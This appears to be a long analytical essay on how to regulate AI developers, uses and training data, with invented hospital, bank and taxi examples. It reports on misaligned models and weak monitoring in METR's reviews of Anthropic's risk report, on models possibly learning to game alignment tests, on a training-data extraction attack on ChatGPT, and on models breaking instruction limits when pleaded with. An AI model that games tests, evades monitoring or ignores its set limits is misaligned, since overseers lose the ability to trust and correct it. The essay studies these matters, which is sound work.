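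A revenue threshold can miss developers that a spending threshold might catch. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. Such a company could spend heavily on dangerous research for years and never reach $500 million in sales. New York's original spending test might have covered it, but the amended revenue test would not. A developer that gives its models away can also have a large effect on the world with very little revenue.

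No spending threshold deals well with cheap successors. The Chinese company DeepSeek said that the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. A month later it released R1, an open-weight model built on V3 that followed OpenAI's approach to reasoning. A small American company could train a model like that further for a tiny fraction of $1 billion. The original developer might be abroad, and a company rule cannot make it change copies that others have already downloaded.

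Ball and Ramakrishnan write that if dangerous abilities spread to many companies, rules for the biggest developers would still be necessary but might not be adequate. For the remaining risk, they write, "we do not have any very good answer", though they suggest strengthening critical infrastructure against attack. They think strict controls on possessing models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without cooperation between countries.

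The spending threshold also misses ordinary harm from mid-sized companies. If the invented developer spends $300 million a year, a $1 billion threshold would not cover it, although the hospital, the bank and the taxi fleet all depend on its model. Even if SB 53 did cover the developer, it would not require a fix for the dropped "not", because a wrong penicillin record and a closed bridge fall far short of 50 casualties.

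### Banks, drugs and overnight changes

The fourth premise explains why Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer banking to medicine as a template for AI regulation. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, while a drug that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous because of what its maker does later. When risk depends on the company's continuing conduct, they argue, the law should regulate the company.

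AI services can change that fast. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on X for about 16 hours. Its developer, xAI, blamed an update to the software that fed instructions to the chatbot, not the underlying language model. A regulator that had approved the model would have had nothing new to review.

The contrast with medicine is not sharp, since drug regulators also inspect factories and collect reports of side effects for as long as a drug is on sale. The contrast also depends on how the developer distributes its model. A company that runs the model on its own servers can alter it, watch for misuse and switch it off, much as a bank manages its accounts. A company that publishes open weights can do none of this to the copies people download. Its model resembles a drug that has already been sold, except that users can modify it. Continuous supervision of the company therefore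 suits developers that host their models, but is a poor fit for those that publish open weights.

### Regulating the use instead

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) that a developer cannot make a model safe in isolation. Their example is a phishing email, which tricks people into giving away passwords. Its text may be identical to honest marketing. The link and the sender's intention make it criminal, and the model that writes the text may have access to neither. An email provider can check the link, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences there. An IEEE Spectrum article from February 2026 took a similar position in its title, *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*.

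The missing "not" partly fits this view. The error matters little in a film summary but a great deal in a list of allergies, and the hospital knows which it is dealing with. Ball and Ramakrishnan agree that safety often depends on the system around a model, and they conclude that the law should oversee the company that builds and runs most of that system.

They give three reasons for not relying on rules about use. Some faults, such as a tendency to deceive, would arise during training, and users could not detect them and might be harmed by them. Legislators also cannot list every use in advance, because the technology may create new ones. Finally, they argue that rules on use burden far more people.

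Ball and Ramakrishnan's example for the last point is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and corporate users to write risk management plans and impact assessments for AI that made decisions with a "material impact" on access to jobs or to services such as banking and healthcare. "Decision" could include small choices along the way. On their reading, a small business that advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

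HB 1709 shows that a vague rule on use can spread to millions of harmless activities, but not that a rule on developers could replace a well-drafted rule on lending. Ball and Ramakrishnan say the bill exempted users that the federal government classes as small businesses. A large employer could have faced the problem, but because the bill defined a decision so broadly, which lawmakers can change. The American rule that lenders must give reasons for refusing credit also regulates a use, and it has applied for decades without requiring every lender to assess every piece of software. Texas went on to pass a narrower AI law in 2025, aimed mainly at intentional misuse. Ball and Ramakrishnan also say that impact assessments for AI in loans or health insurance could be reasonable.

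British policy shows a weakness of regulating AI only by its use. In a 2023 white paper, the government proposed to do this through existing regulators. In its February 2024 response to the consultation, it accepted that this approach might not be enough for the most capable general-purpose models. Existing law mostly applies to the organisations that deploy AI, and they may be badly placed to identify or reduce risks that come from the model. The government therefore made a case for binding duties on a small number of developers. Its successor promised in July 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models, but had introduced no bill by the end of 2025.

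The British argument fits the invented hospital, and it applies to deliberate misuse too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company saw and blocked potential attempts to use its models for bioweapons (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). No hospital or email provider could have done that. Rules on use still work better where a competent organisation, such as a bank, stands between the model and the person it might harm. They offer little protection where there is no such organisation, or where the fault cannot be seen from outside the developer.

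### What outsiders learn inside a developer

Regulators who supervise a developer have difficulty finding out what happens inside it. SB 53 leaves large developers to write their own frameworks, and holding them to what they write gives them a reason to promise less. Mowshowitz lists criticisms from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, including that Anthropic created a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy, with nothing binding on the use of models inside the company. Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility.

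METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report offers some evidence of what an independent examiner can add. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's claim that misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. The three METR researchers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less credit to its safeguards and training, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. If limited ability is the main reason to think the risk is low, that reason weakens as models improve, which favours repeated examination over a single approval.

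Jurkovic and colleagues also read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, and these led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was limited, however, because they worked only from the company's internal report and Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage. It removed nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions.

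METR saw much more for its second review, which covered the risk that AI might dangerously speed up AI research. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but it thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold by 15 July. An outside opinion was worth having on this point because Anthropic had both set the threshold and decided whether its models had crossed it.

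Anthropic agreed to both reviews. It now plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It would also publish how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power. These are properties of the company, which a threshold on a single model does not measure. Unlike bank examiners, however, these evaluators need the company's invitation, and a developer with more to hide could decline to issue one.

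Illinois's compulsory audits will remove some of that discretion from 2028, but auditors also need a standard to audit against. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. A bank examiner can compare predicted defaults with real ones. An AI auditor could probably confirm that a developer had followed its own framework, but would have much less evidence for judging whether the framework worked.

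## Regulating the data

Outside examiners given access to a developer could inspect its training data as well as its safety procedures. Regulating data is attractive because many countries already have laws that still apply when information passes from one organisation to another. But people who want to regulate AI through its data may have any of three concerns. Some ask whether the developer had a legal right to use its training data. Others worry that the data contains dangerous knowledge, such as how to break into computers. The third concern is the information given to the finished system, which privacy and credit laws limit for hospitals and banks. Each concern needs its own rules, because a developer could license every page it used and still train a model that writes computer viruses.

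### The right to train

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. The controller, which is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, needs a legal basis such as consent. Under the purpose limitation rule, it must also state a specific purpose when it collects the data, and it may not later use the data in a way incompatible with that purpose. Compatibility depends on how closely the two purposes are linked, the setting in which people gave the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect those people, and safeguards such as encryption.

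In the invented example, the modifier retrained the model on doctors' notes. Patients gave their doctors that information to get treatment, and building a commercial product is a different purpose. The modifier could reply that the product helps doctors treat patients, or it could call the work scientific research, which the GDPR treats as compatible with the original purpose if suitable safeguards exist. Health data also needs a separate justification because the law gives it special protection.

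The developer has a harder problem, because it cannot say what a general-purpose model is for. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, lets developers state the purpose by describing the type of model and the functions it could technically perform. This is practical, but such a broad purpose rules out very little.

Brain recordings are an example of data that can be reused for purposes far from the original one. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) describes general-purpose models trained to predict short hidden stretches of a recording. Much of the data comes from hospitals and research projects that gathered it under strict rules, sometimes decades ago, and developers now combine it with recordings from commercial headbands. One such model, BrainWave, learned to detect early Alzheimer's disease from only five examples. Somebody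 who gave a recording to an epilepsy study could not have agreed to that use, because nobody had thought of it at the time.

Developers that copy text from the web cannot ask millions of strangers for consent, so they usually rely on another legal basis, "legitimate interests". They must have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, need the personal data to pursue it, and show that people's rights do not outweigh it. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, explained how this test applies to AI in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*. Under the opinion, a developer can strengthen its case by skipping websites whose operators object to copying, or by letting people opt out before training starts. The EDPB did not analyse purpose compatibility (whether data collected for one purpose may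 be used for another), which it left to the national authorities.

### When a model contains personal data

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so it matters whether a trained model still contains personal data. A model's parameters can retain enough of its training text to reproduce some passages. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues told ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, and it eventually began to output pieces of its training data, including real people's contact details.

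According to the EDPB, a trained model is not always anonymous. To claim that a model is anonymous, its developer must show that people are very unlikely to extract personal data from it or to get that data, deliberately or by accident, in answer to a question, even if they use every method that could reasonably be expected. Authorities decide case by case from the developer's evidence, such as how it cleaned the data and how well the model resisted attacks. A model trained on recordings of one person to imitate their voice can never qualify as anonymous. Any model's status could also change, because researchers keep finding better ways to extract data.

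Anonymity largely determines whether unlawful training affects the organisations that use a model later. The EDPB considers three situations:

- The developer runs the model itself, and the model still contains personal data. The authority decides case by case whether the unlawful training makes the later use unlawful too. If it orders the developer to delete the data, the developer cannot go on using that data.
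- Another organisation runs the model, and the model still contains personal data. The authority asks whether that organisation made a suitable check before using it, including where the data came from and whether an authority or a court had found a breach. Riskier uses call for a more thorough check.
- The model is anonymous. The GDPR does not apply to running it, so the unlawful training does not affect later users. They must still follow the GDPR for any personal data that they put in themselves.

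The hospital is in the second situation if its note-taker retains details of real patients from the doctors' notes. It could ask the vendor where the notes came from and search for official rulings, but it cannot inspect the developer's original data. In the third situation, oddly, a developer could use millions of people's data unlawfully and end up with a model that everyone else can use lawfully, although an authority could still punish the developer for the training.

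### Deletion orders

An authority that finds unlawful training can fine the developer or make it delete the offending data. If the developer cannot separate that data from the rest, the EDPB says the authority may order it to delete the whole dataset or the model itself, where proportionate. Retraining the model could be enough instead.

American regulators have already used this remedy. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had deceptively collected Facebook users' data, to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it. In 2021 the FTC reached a settlement requiring Everalbum, a photo storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition, to delete the models as well as the pictures it should not have kept. In 2022 WW International, the company behind Weight Watchers, had to destroy algorithms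 because its diet app had collected children's data without their parents' permission. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, agreed to delete the images and the algorithms built on them, and to tell outside companies to do the same.

These orders removed the benefit of the misconduct, which a fine may not do. But each order concerned a narrow tool. If an authority ordered the hypothetical developer to delete its model because of one unlawful collection of emails, the hospital, the bank and the taxi fleet would all lose their assistants for a reason unrelated to how well the assistants work. An authority that has to act proportionately would probably hesitate to give such an order.

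Removing only the offending information would be a better remedy if it worked reliably. Retraining a large model from scratch without the data works but is very expensive, so researchers have developed "unlearning" methods that adjust a finished model. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested some of these methods and then compressed the models by storing their parameters less precisely, as companies often do to save memory. When the methods were designed to preserve general abilities, the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. After compression, they retained 83%. A regulator that tested only the uncompressed version could wrongly conclude that the information was gone.

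### The Italian fine

The Italian authority, the Garante, continued its case after its 2023 order against ChatGPT. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. It accused the company of training the models behind ChatGPT without first identifying a legal basis. It also complained that OpenAI had not reported a data breach, had given people too little information, had no system for checking users' ages, and had not run an earlier campaign.

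On 18 March 2026 a Rome court, the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), annulled the decision because the Garante no longer had the power to make it. The GDPR gives one lead authority responsibility for a company that has an establishment in the EU and handles data across borders. OpenAI had no such establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so each national authority could act. But the Irish authority formally became the lead on 15 February 2024, after OpenAI set up a subsidiary there. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that were complete by then. The court held that any case without a final decision should have moved to Ireland.

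The court never considered whether the training was lawful. According to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026), other European authorities had already sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland, which could now take up the remaining questions. In *Establish, Then Escape?*, legal scholars on the European Law Blog dispute the court's reasoning and warn that it leaves a gap in enforcement around a product's launch. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the Garante's decision as the only final one of its kind in Europe.

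The case shows that a law about data can still depend on where the company has its office. It also weakens the check that the EDPB expects deployers to make. A European hospital looking for a final GDPR ruling against the training of a generative model would now find none, but it could infer little from that about whether the training was lawful.

### Publishing the sources

Two newer laws make developers disclose something about their training data without waiting for an investigation. Under the EU AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content, including those that release open weights. Providers fill in a Commission template from July 2025, naming the main public datasets, stating whether they used licensed material, their users' data or text written by other AI models, and describing how they handled copyright holders' objections. They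 must also list the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content copied, though small companies can list fewer. For models already on the market in August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to publish the summary. The EU's AI Office has had to ask about some missing summaries.

California's AB 2013, in effect since January 2026, covers generative AI that the public can use, including systems released since 2022. Developers must post a description of their datasets on their websites that gives the sources or owners, the rough number of items, the dates of collection, and whether the data includes copyrighted or personal information. Anyone who substantially modifies a system has the same duty. The law doesn't count a hospital's medical staff as members of the public, so an AI note-taker sold only to hospitals probably falls outside it.

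These summaries could help a newspaper find out whether a developer copied its articles, or give a data protection authority a reason to ask questions. They are too general to show whether a particular patient's notes are in the data. They also depend on the developer knowing where its data came from, and developers often build datasets from other people's datasets. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre et al., 2023) examined more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting websites omitted the licence for more than 70% of them. More than half of the listed licences were wrong. A developer could honestly repeat such errors in its summary.

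### Dangerous knowledge

A model can still learn something harmful from lawful data. In *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024), Gupta, Walker and colleagues argue that regulators pay too much attention to a model's size and training computation, and too little to its training data. They compare two models on RefCOCO, a test in which a model must mark the part of a picture that matches a description. The score, out of 100, measures how closely the marked region overlaps the correct one on average. Google's PaliGemma, with about 3 billion parameters, scored 73.4. UniLSeg, a more specialised model with about 170 million parameters, scored 81.7.

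A model with roughly one-eighteenth of the parameters therefore did better, which is good evidence that size alone is a misleading guide to ability. But the two models differ in design as well as in training data, so the comparison cannot show how much the data contributed. It also doesn't show whether a regulator could have prevented the ability by controlling the data. Gupta and colleagues mention that the same skill can help to assess damaged buildings or to pick military targets. An inspector could not tell from the training pictures which use a customer had in mind.

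The argument for controlling data is stronger where the data itself is harmful. Models tend to memorise unusual items, so they can retain a small amount of harmful material even among billions of ordinary pages. A model that has never seen the link between a person and their social security number is very unlikely to reveal it. Laws already restrict personal information, classified documents and images of child sexual abuse, and Gupta and colleagues would extend such laws to AI instead of inventing new categories of model.

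Gupta and colleagues recognise that a model can also produce harmful content from harmless data, which they call derivation. In their example, a model combines material from introductory physics and chemistry textbooks into instructions for a toy rocket. Neither book contains the instructions, so a filter that looks for rocket designs would let both through. They regard derived content as harder to detect and measure than copied content, and accept that automatic filters are far from perfect.

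Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, propose compulsory filtering anyway, as one of several controls. Large developers and data sellers would also have to disclose their datasets to an outside evaluator, and sellers would have to check who their customers were. People who produce dangerous data could hide a unique marker in it to help reveal whether a model had trained on it. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that data is difficult to control. Unlike a data centre, a dataset fits on ordinary hard drives, and anyone can copy it without the owner losing it. When one model writes the training data for another, the material may never pass through a seller or a public website.

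### What Moonshot's filter achieved

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published a rare comparison of a model with and without such a filter. The model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is open-weight, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as the company's earlier K3 model with much more training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company noticed the model getting better at attacking software as this training increased. Moonshot had not set out to teach it to hack. It traced the skill to security material in the general training data and security exercises among the model's practice tasks, removed both, and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

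Moonshot then tested the models on recently disclosed weaknesses in real software, including the core of the Linux operating system. Each model received the program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the target run code the model chose. A version trained without the removal succeeded in 90.5% of the tasks and the released version in 81%. The older K3 succeeded in 33.3% and DeepSeek's rival open model V4.1-Flash in 85.7%, according to Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

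The filter roughly doubled the share of attacks that failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the success rate had risen by 57.2 points between K3 and the unfiltered version, and the filter reversed only about a sixth of that increase. One reason may be that Moonshot started from K3, so the filter could not remove what K3 had already learned. Another is probably that hacking draws on the same understanding as ordinary programming. Moonshot said it wanted only to avoid making freely available models better at hacking than the strongest closed ones. Even so, anyone who downloads the model could retrain it on the kind of material Moonshot took out.

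Filtering has worked better for biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models kept their other abilities and resisted relearning the subject through up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such text. This suggests that filtering works best when the danger lies in specialised facts and developers filter from the start. But the models could still use dangerous information included in a question, so filtering the training data does not remove the need to monitor what people give a finished system.

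### What a hospital or a bank may put in

In the United States, the privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) let a hospital use patients' records for treatment, payment and its own operations. Most other uses need the patient's written permission. The note-taker's vendor handles records on the hospital's behalf, so it must sign a contract that limits what it does with them. The vendor could not simply use recorded consultations to train a product for another customer. A doctor who pastes a patient's notes into a public chatbot will usually break the rules if the chatbot's maker has no such contract with the hospital, whatever the chatbot is for and whoever trained it.

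HIPAA's protection ends once somebody removes the patients' identities. HIPAA allows this if the hospital or vendor strips out 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and most dates, or if an expert certifies that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. After that, HIPAA doesn't limit what the data is used for, so a vendor whose contract allowed it to remove the identities could train any model it liked.

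If a missing "not" makes a record say that a patient tolerates penicillin, these rules also let the patient ask the hospital to correct it, and the hospital normally has 60 days to respond. In Europe, the GDPR requires the hospital to take reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate, whether a person or a model made the mistake. Neither law requires the developer to repair the model, and the American right to a correction helps only patients who read their records before somebody gives them the wrong drug.

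The bank faces tighter limits on what it may consider. American law generally bars lenders from using medical information to decide whether somebody qualifies for credit, and it bars them from basing the decision on race, religion or sex. From 20 November 2026, EU countries had to apply new rules that keep health data and information from social networks out of consumer credit assessments. An examiner can check a scorecard by reading the list of items it uses. But the loan assistant reads whole documents, and a bank statement may show payments to a cancer clinic or a church. The bank would have to remove those entries before the assistant read the statement, or find a way to show that they did not affect its suggestion.

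Credit law also lets people correct mistakes in the data, but that would not help in the example, where the assistant misreads a correct report. If a lender refuses somebody because of a credit report, it must say which agency supplied the report. The applicant can then dispute an error, and the agency normally has 30 days to investigate. In the example, the report correctly says that the applicant has not missed a payment, so the agency would find nothing wrong and close the dispute.

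Rules of this kind do almost nothing for the taxi fleet, because a police notice about a closed bridge contains no personal data. They apply at the hospital, but they do not distinguish between uses with very different risks. Doctors there could start asking the note-taker which drug to prescribe without breaking HIPAA's limits on using records, because writing a note and choosing a drug both count as treatment.

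## When a model is put to a new purpose

A doctor who asks an AI note-taking tool which drug to prescribe has given it a new purpose without changing the software. Product law is poorly suited to this because it starts from the purpose the maker states. The developer of a general-purpose model states no particular purpose, or disclaims risky ones such as giving medical advice. People soon find that the model can do those things anyway.

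### Intended, foreseeable and actual use

Lawyers distinguish between a product's intended, foreseeable and actual uses. The maker of a kitchen chair intends people to sit on it and can foresee that some will stand on it to change a light bulb. One buyer actually uses it to hold a fire door open.

Whether device law applies depends on the maker's intention, and foreseeable use matters only once it does apply. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* (Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2025) describes how EU law then requires the maker to define "reasonably foreseeable misuse", estimate the risks and keep looking for off-label use after sale. The note-taker's vendor sells it as a clerical tool, so device law doesn't require anyone to list its foreseeable misuses, even though the most obvious is asking it medical questions. Actual use matters mainly in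 rules about conduct. For example, a lender must explain why it refused an applicant, whatever the supplier meant its software to do.

A language model that is already a medical device can also be used beyond its stated purpose. Onitiu and colleagues imagine software that helps family doctors spot lung cancer on X-rays of patients aged 40 to 85. A doctor might ask it to rule out a lung abscess, though the maker assessed the risks only for cancer. They want makers to consider the likely users and what might go wrong before stating the intended use. That should catch the obvious departures from that use but not all of them, because nobody can list every question a doctor might ask.

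### The precedent of off-label prescribing

Doctors have long used approved products for purposes that no authority has approved, such as treating a different disease or age group. This is called off-label use. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford estimated in 2006 that it made up about a fifth of the prescribing they studied in American doctors' offices, and that most of this off-label use had little or no scientific support.

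American law lets a licensed doctor prescribe a drug for an unapproved use because the FDA regulates products and leaves the practice of medicine to the states and the profession. The manufacturer may answer doctors' questions about that use and, within limits, share research on it, but may not promote it. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline paid $3 billion to settle a case that partly concerned its promotion of an antidepressant for children. If a patient is harmed, the doctor is liable for a careless choice, and the manufacturer may be liable for promoting the use or hiding a danger it knew about.

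The rule on promotion applies well to AI. If the vendor's salesperson told the hospital that the note-taker could also rank emergency patients, that remark would be evidence of intended use and could make the product a medical device. The doctor's freedom is harder to extend to AI because it depends on an authority having already examined the product for some use, and on a licensed person choosing for one patient. No authority has examined the note-taker for any medical purpose, and the next person to find a new use for it may be an unlicensed clerk.

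### Can instructions hold a model to its purpose?

A vendor might tell the model to stay within its purpose. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested this on 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3. They told each model that it was a decision support tool without FDA authorisation, and that it must not give specific diagnoses or treatment orders, especially in emergencies. These instructions reflected the exemption for advice that a doctor can check. In a second version of the test, they added 48 examples from FDA guidance of what did and did not count as a device.

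Each model then received a question about preventive care, a question about an emergency such as a stroke or an overdose, and a plea from a "desperate intern" who didn't know what to do. The researchers ran each set of requests five times in each of five medical settings, so each figure below is based on 25 answers.

| Device-like answers | GPT-4, rules only | GPT-4, rules and examples | Llama-3, rules only | Llama-3, rules and examples |
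|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Intern's plea | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

Both models followed the rules when little was at stake and often broke them in an emergency. The 48 examples had no overall effect on the emergency answers.

The study is better evidence that instructions fail than that the answers were dangerous. Advising a bystander at an overdose to give naloxone, the antidote, is better than refusing to answer. Weissman and colleagues point out that device law has no category for a tool aimed at bystanders. They judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, which is hard to reconcile with their own examples of Llama-3 recommending aspirin for an opioid overdose and for an acute stroke, where it can make bleeding worse.

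Developers have since replaced both models, and the FDA's January 2026 guidance is more tolerant of single recommendations, so a repeat of the study might classify some answers differently. Weissman and colleagues suggest that regulators may need a way to authorise "generalized" decision support without tying it to one condition. They also mention approving the company instead, much as the Pre-Cert pilot tried to do, but they doubt that this would guarantee much.

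### Whisper in the consulting room

In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-to-text model that anyone could download. OpenAI advised against using it in high-risk settings. In October 2024 the Associated Press reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems were using a note-taking tool from the company Nabla, which ran on a version of Whisper adapted to medical language. The tool deleted the recordings, so a doctor could not check a note against what the patient had said.

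By then researchers had measured how often Whisper invented text. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) used nearly 40 hours of recorded interviews with 437 people, some with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They cut the recordings into 13,140 segments of about ten seconds and ran them through Whisper in April and May 2023. In 187 segments, or 1.4%, Whisper added phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. About 38% of the invented passages were harmful, for example because they described violence or made up a person's relatives or state of health.

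A ten-minute consultation contains 60 such segments, so at a rate of 1.4%, more than half of such consultations would include at least one invented passage if the errors fell evenly. The rate was higher for speakers with aphasia (1.7%) than for the others (1.2%), and longer pauses made an invention more likely. A vendor that tested only on fluent speakers would therefore underestimate the rate for stroke patients with aphasia.

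When the researchers reran the 187 segments in December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, only 12 still produced invented text. Services from five rival companies produced none on the same segments, but the comparison favours them because the researchers had picked segments on which Whisper had failed.

Later studies have concentrated on recordings with no speech, where any text the model produces is invented. Barański and colleagues (2025) found in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* that Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of such recordings, a figure cited in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). Using a different set of sounds, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) cut the same version's rate from 86.88% to 27.33% by adjusting its internal signals, as reported in *Whisper Hallucination Detection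 and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*. Neither study's figures are comparable with the 1.4%, which came from real speech. Together, the studies suggest that the fault can be reduced but had not gone away by 2026. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), developers have also trained other speech models on Whisper's transcripts, so the fault may have spread.

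OpenAI's warning did not stop clinics from using Whisper, because a developer's warning puts no legal duty on those who use its model. The note-taking tools looked clerical, so the FDA had no reason to review them. Academics with an archive of recordings, and then journalists, exposed the problem.

### The clerk and the queue

Suppose a clerk at the hospital's emergency desk records patients describing their symptoms and uses the note-taker to rank the patients by urgency. This is triage, which decides who sees a doctor first. One woman says her chest pain does not ease when she rests. The model leaves out the "not", and she goes to the back of the queue because pain that eases with rest is usually less urgent.

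| Approach | What could bring the new use to an authority's attention | When |
|---|---|---|
| Product approval (FDA) | An injury report, or an advertisement in which the vendor offers triage | After harm, if at all |
| Supervising the hospital | A complaint that an emergency patient did not get the medical examination that American law requires | After a complaint |
| Licensing the worker | A complaint to a nursing board, where a state reserves triage for nurses | After a complaint |
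| Regulating the developer | Nothing, since one misplaced patient is far below the threshold for catastrophic risk | Never |
| Regulating the data | Little, since HIPAA lets the hospital use records for treatment | Probably never |
| EU AI Act | The hospital's own recognition that it has changed the system's purpose | From December 2027 |

The EU rule is the only one in the table that is triggered by a change of purpose. The Act lists triage of emergency patients as a high-risk purpose, and an organisation that gives an ordinary AI system a listed purpose takes on the duties of a provider. The hospital would therefore have to assess the note-taker for triage as though it had built the tool. It is unclear whether one clerk's improvised use counts as a decision by the hospital, and no authority will learn of that use unless somebody at the hospital reports it.

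### The case for relying on the deployer

This supports the view that only the deployer can see a change of purpose. Asking a model to "put these patients in order" is harmless in a training exercise but dangerous at an emergency desk, and a hospital manager who sees the difference can tell the clerk to stop that night. If the model does not reliably follow instructions, somebody has to supervise the people who use it, much as bank examiners expect banks to do.

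A vendor that runs the software on its own servers could also notice a new kind of request and block it, if its contract allows it to inspect requests. Many hospitals lack the resources to monitor AI tools, according to MedTech Dive, and would rather manufacturers did it.

A maker with data from hundreds of hospitals is well placed to notice that a model's accuracy is slipping, but not that a clerk at one hospital has started using it to sort patients. Arnold & Porter notes that the FDA has asked how to share monitoring among makers, clinicians, hospitals and professional bodies. Dividing it this way would be more useful than giving the whole task to either the maker or the hospital.

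### Chatbots with no deployer

When someone at home asks a chatbot about chest pain, no hospital, manager or doctor supervises the exchange. The EU AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so there is no deployer to regulate in this case.

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets people upload their medical records and get help understanding test results and preparing for appointments. OpenAI stated that it is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), Martin and Peile, both at Harvard, argue that this disclaimer does not settle the product's intended use. The FDA can infer a maker's intention from other evidence, including the product's design and what the maker knows about how customers use it. OpenAI knows that people ask its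 chatbot about their health. Martin and Peile reason that if OpenAI leaves them free to seek a diagnosis, that freedom is part of the design and so part of the intended use.

Failing to prevent a use is weak evidence of intending it. If it were enough, every general chatbot, and perhaps every search engine, would count as a medical device. Under a 2021 FDA rule, a company's knowledge of off-label use is also not enough by itself to prove intent for products the agency has already authorised. The case for intent is stronger for ChatGPT Health than for ordinary ChatGPT, because OpenAI built a feature specifically to read people's medical records.

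The FDA has not resolved this. The exemption for decision support covers software for professionals, not chatbots for patients. But the August discussion paper, as quoted by Covington, says that "some or all" generative AI functions now in use in healthcare may fall outside the focus of device oversight. The British medicines regulator similarly wrote in 2023 that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a device if its developer makes no medical claims for it.

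Companies therefore have an incentive to claim less for a product, even if it does more, because claiming less can reduce their obligations. UpDoc, the FDA-cleared product that contains a language model, has one stated purpose, managing type 2 diabetes, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device*. A chatbot that will discuss any disease has had no such review.

In January 2026 the FDA issued guidance that allows general wellness products, which are not devices, to suggest seeing a clinician. In *AHA Responds to FDA Request for Input*, the American Hospital Association asks the agency to clarify or remove that part. The concern is reasonable, because an app that tells some people to see a doctor may lead others to think they don't need to.

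The law may go unenforced even when an app openly claims a medical purpose. *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market* (Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert, 2025) examines a blood pressure app with a GPT-4 chat function called "AI Doctor". By June 2024 people had downloaded the app an estimated 5 million times. The researchers consider it a medical device because of its claimed purpose, but it had no approval in the EU or the United States. In one test they described chest pain and shortness of breath after a long flight, which can be signs of a blood clot in the lung. The app suggested jet lag and recommended rest, fluids and light exercise. Two doctors judged its advice inappropriate in all three test cases.

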